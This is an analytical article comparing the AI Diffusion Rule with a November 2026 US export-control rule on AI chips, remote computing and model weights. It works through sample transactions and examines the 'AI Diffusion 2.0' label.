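| 50,000 chips to a Polish cloud company | License or validated end-user status; the order exhausts Poland's quota | No license |
| 50,000 chips to a state-backed buyer in the United Arab Emirates | Same as Poland | License, with no published quota |
| 20,000 chips for a US cloud company's own site in Malaysia | Validated end-user status, with limits | No license, but the seller reports |
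| 1,500 chips for a Malaysian company with local customers | No license, but advance notice to BIS | License, with case-by-case review |
| 1,000 chips in Japan, rented to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | No license for the rental | License, with case-by-case review |
| Closed model weights to a data center in Poland | License and probable refusal if a Polish company receives them; no license for a US developer's own secure site | No license |

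### Chips for Poland and the Emirates

Fifty thousand H100s have a total TPP of 791.6 million, and the old rule allowed Poland 790 million for 2025 through 2027. A license for 49,898 chips would have fit within that quota. The company could probably have bought the other 102 under License Exception LPP, because small orders did not count toward the quota. After that, every other Polish buyer without special status would have been limited to small orders, unless the Polish government negotiated a double quota.

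The order is much larger in TPP if the chips are newer. Fifty thousand GB300s come to about 3 billion TPP, almost four times the standard quota and nearly twice the doubled one. To buy them, the Polish company would have needed national validated end-user status, whose ceiling had risen to about 4.3 billion TPP by the last quarter of 2026. To get that status, it would have had to meet the security standards and, on the stricter reading of the rule, wait for an arrangement between Poland and the United States.

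Under the November 2026 rule, neither order needs a license, because Poland is outside the restricted Country Groups and isn't one of the five new countries. The seller still has to find out whether the data center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, but it doesn't have to count the chips already in Poland.

The old rule applied the same ceiling and review policy to Poland and the United Arab Emirates. A supplier equipping sites in both countries would still have had to file two applications, because the instructions that CustomsMobile still carried in August 2026 required a separate license and TPP total for each country with an allocation.

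Now only the Emirati order needs a license, because BIS restored the 2023 requirement for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS may also have restored the presumption of approval that went with it. BIS has no published cap on how many chips it can approve.

Recent practice suggests that BIS will approve large orders. In 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 GB300s for the Emirati company G42, a total of about 2.1 billion TPP and more than two and a half times the old quota for the whole country. An Emirati company with national status could have held that much under the AI Diffusion Rule, but not until the second quarter of 2026. For a favored Emirati buyer, the two regimes therefore differ more in how it gets chips than in how many it can get. The old rule published the ceiling and the security standards in advance, whereas G42's terms came out of private negotiations.

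State backing probably helps in both regimes, because a company close to its government is well placed to obtain the official assurances that national status required and that Washington has since asked for in the Gulf.

### Two data centers in Malaysia

An American cloud company planning a site in Malaysia would most likely have used universal validated end-user status, which would have let it place at most 7 percent of its computing power there. To put 20,000 H100s at the site, it would have had to own at least 285,715 in total, with half in the United States. The largest cloud companies could have met that condition easily. A newer company with 30,000 chips could have put only 2,100 in Malaysia.

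The smaller company could instead have applied for national status, which had no geographic shares, but it would then have depended on the Malaysian government's relations with Washington. According to CustomsMobile, a company with universal status also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorization, and BIS could respond by requiring a license or adding conditions.

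Since the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the American company has needed no approval for the site, whatever its size. The seller reports the shipment to BIS. Gayed describes the reports as monthly, with the first due on December 1.

The Malaysian company's 1,500 chips have a total TPP of about 23.7 million, within the 26.9 million that LPP allowed each buyer per year. Under the old rule, the company would have signed a statement and waited for the seller to notify BIS in advance, but now it needs a license.

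A larger Malaysian order would need a license under either rule. An order of 5,000 H100s, for example, would have used about 10 percent of Malaysia's quota under the old rule, and BIS would have reviewed it with a presumption of approval. BIS now reviews such an order case by case. The Malaysian company loses that presumption but no longer has to worry that a competitor will use up the quota first.

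### A rental in Japan

A Japanese data center would have received its GB300s under License Exception AIA, the exception for close allies, and could have rented them out as long as it kept its promise about training the most advanced models.

That promise would seldom have affected a rental of this size. If "most advanced" meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the old rule's threshold for controlling weights, a thousand GB300s would take about 19 months to reach it, using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed. The Singapore subsidiary could have spent that time training smaller models or running finished ones for its customers.

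If it had then trained a closed model above the threshold, the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied to the weights. Sending them from Japan to Singapore or China would have required a license, which BIS would normally have refused. BIS would have tried to control the result of the rental after the computing was done, when the developer already had a model that someone could copy in hours. To enforce the license requirement, BIS would have had to notice the transfer.

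Under the November 2026 rule, the Japanese operator needs a BIS license before the rental begins, because the rented chips have a total TPP of about 60 million, five times the threshold in § 744.24. The subsidiary's address in Singapore doesn't matter, because its parent is in China. The only use that would exempt the rental is running commercial recommender systems.

If the subsidiary wanted to own the chips instead, the seller would need a license under either regime because of the headquarters test.

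### Model weights in Poland

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the model is stronger than the best open ones. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the company could have stored the weights in its own Polish data center without a license if the site met the security standards. To give the weights to a Polish company, it would have needed a license and would probably not have received one.

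Polish customers could still have used the model, because the developer could have kept the weights in Germany and let them send questions over the internet, which the old rule did not restrict. The control would have mattered more to a Polish bank or hospital that wanted the model on its own machines, perhaps to keep confidential records on site.

The developer can now send the weights without a license to that bank and to a Malaysian company, even though the Malaysian company would need a license for a server to run the model on.

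### A worldwide default and a list of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every foreign shipment of the more powerful chips unless an exception applied, while the new rule requires one only in specified cases. The five additions bring the list of restricted countries to about 50, and shipments to other countries usually need a license only because of who the buyer is or whom the data center serves.

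A list burdens low-risk countries much less. Swiss hospitals and Indian universities no longer have to certify anything before buying a few servers. But BIS has to notice where smugglers go next and add that country to the list before it can require licenses for ordinary buyers there. The old worldwide requirement would already have applied, although a small front company could still have used LPP to collect up to 1,699 H100s a year.

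The new rule also gives countries no obvious way to improve their position. The old rule set out the terms for a higher cap, although governments disliked them. Malaysia and Singapore can offer to cooperate, but BIS hasn't told them what would get them off the new list.

BIS complained in May 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The new rule downgrades far fewer, but does so more pointedly. The old rule put Singapore in the same group as Switzerland, Israel and Poland, whereas the new one names it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported the government's reply that it took its reputation seriously. The government also said it did not condone companies that used a connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws.

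### Quotas and a threshold

The old country quota and the new 12 million TPP threshold both add up the computing power of many chips. The quota covered licensed purchases by ordinary buyers in a country, whoever their customers were, while the threshold covers only computing power supplied to customers from China and other embargoed countries, at one data center or a group of linked ones. If a Polish company fills ten buildings with chips for Polish customers, none of those chips count toward the threshold.

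But the threshold doesn't limit the total. If 65 unconnected data centers in Norway each rented just under 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, they would together supply about 780 million TPP without a license. That is nearly as much as the old rule allowed all ordinary buyers in a middle-group country to import in three years. A national quota would have covered such a buildup in Brazil or Malaysia, whoever the customers were, as long as ordinary buyers placed large orders.

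Both numbers also become stricter as chips improve, because fewer chips are needed to reach them. A quota of 790 million TPP equals 49,898 H100s but only about 13,000 GB300s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a fixed number would have increasingly constrained everyone in the middle group, including hospitals and phone companies, while the § 744.24 threshold affects Chinese customers and the operators that serve them. BIS had planned to raise the ceilings for validated end users over time to account for better chips. Its description of the new control includes no similar adjustment, so each new generation of chips will bring more ordinary rentals under the control unless BIS amends the threshold.

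### Rationing in advance and checking customers

To set quotas, BIS had to estimate years ahead how many chips each kind of buyer could safely have, but it didn't need to find out what every buyer intended. A buyer that lied about its customers still couldn't easily exceed the quota through legal purchases. The drawback was that an honest buyer could be refused because others had ordered first.

Section 744.24 reverses those errors. An honest Polish company can buy as many chips as it can pay for, but so can a company that hides its Chinese customers, until it is caught. BIS has also moved much of the work to sellers and data centers, which must investigate customers and their owners. A seller may have to determine whether a Dubai company's real owner lives in Beijing, which is harder than checking that a form is signed. The old rule also required plenty of paperwork, but much of it consisted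 of standard certifications and running totals.

The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), had objected that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed licensing and quotas on mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size". It rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect most AI technology. The objection was fair about the rule's reach, since even small orders came with conditions, but "regardless" was an overstatement, because the rule had exceptions for small orders and gaming chips.

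The remote-access control addresses both parts of that objection, because it has a size threshold and exempts recommender systems. The five-country requirement addresses neither part, and SIA's complaint fits that requirement better than it fit the old rule.

### Where the new rule is stricter

BIS has most clearly tightened its controls on small buyers in the five countries and on large Chinese tenants anywhere abroad. Small buyers in the Gulf are also worse off, because they lost LPP.

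Cloud companies from allied countries have also lost some freedom to build abroad. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Japanese company with 300,000 H100s could have obtained universal status and put up to 21,000 of them in Malaysia without individual licenses. Under the new rule, that company needs a license even for its first server there. The old rule favored American companies in some ways, but it offered Japanese and German companies the same program for building abroad.

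In Germany, the comparison is less clear. Under the old rule, a German data center would have signed one standard form. Now it signs no form, but its suppliers must ask about its customers, and it must check those customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This will probably be easy for a data center that serves only German companies, but one that sells through resellers in several countries may find it harder than anything the AI Diffusion Rule required.

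The changes to the foundry rule, a separate measure that the six transactions leave out, also make the controls stricter.

### Where the label came from

The phrase "diffusion 2.0" circulated in March 2026, eight months before BIS issued the new rule. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) attributed it to an unnamed industry source, who was describing a different text, the Commerce Department's worldwide licensing draft.

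Two days later, *Trump's Own Commerce Department Drafts 'Diffusion 2.0' Global AI Chip Controls* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, repeated the phrase and attributed it to "industry sources". The post also draws on Axios's reporting, so it is weak evidence that more than one person was using the label.

The source meant the label as a criticism. Chipmakers had fought the AI Diffusion Rule as too restrictive, and President Trump opposed anything that resembled it, so the comparison was also a good way to turn the White House against the draft. A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", which is hard to reconcile with a 129-page document that a source described as the sixth version from BIS. The review was due to end on March 12, and the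 department withdrew the draft the next day, though there is no public evidence that the label caused the withdrawal.

The label "AI Diffusion 2.0" was about half right for the March draft, because the draft had the old rule's worldwide requirement but not its privileged group of allies or its control on model weights.

No named official, lawyer or company appears to have applied the label "AI Diffusion 2.0" to the November 2026 rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* came closest, calling the measure the Trump administration's "cut-down AI diffusion rule" while BIS was still preparing the remote-access controls.

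### Does it fit the November rule?

The comparison has some merit. Morrison Foerster described the old framework as broad license requirements with exceptions that carried onerous conditions. The five-country requirement works similarly, though its main exception, for American companies, is much simpler.

BIS also kept some parts of the old rule. American jurisdiction still covers advanced chips made abroad, whatever country they go to, and § 744.24 depends on that reach. The control on rentals has a partial precedent in the promise about training that buyers in allied countries made under the old rule. CSIS described the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. In November 2026, BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule in a single document, with much the same aim.

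Besides closing off China's access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the AI Diffusion Rule to influence how much computing power friendly countries and companies could accumulate, and to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and allied countries. The rule therefore set a quota for Poland and required American cloud companies to keep a specified share of their capacity in the United States. The November 2026 rule has no such limits. The BIS press release gave its purpose as ensuring that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". Moolenaar's statement for the Select Committee on the CCP likewise presented the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

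Gayed goes further and makes a free-market case for the change. He is right that BIS ended a system for rationing chips worldwide. He is less convincing when he counts the exclusion for American companies in the rule's favor, because the exclusion protects them from a burden that BIS had just placed on their competitors. Gayed also recommended NVIDIA's shares in the same article, which gave him a reason to emphasize the good news for the company.

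The label "AI Diffusion 2.0" is misleading for the November 2026 rule because it suggests that most of the world again needs US permission to buy chips. "Cut-down AI diffusion rule" is more accurate, but it still wrongly implies that the rule derives from the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule builds mostly on the rules of 2022 and 2023, which supplied the Country Groups, the headquarters test, the use of TPP and the idea of controlling chips by end use.

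The comparison could become more accurate if the commerce secretary keeps adding countries to the five. With enough additions, ordinary buyers in most of the world would again need licenses, but without LPP for small orders or AIA for close allies. Even then, there would be no national quotas or controls on model weights unless BIS wrote new ones.
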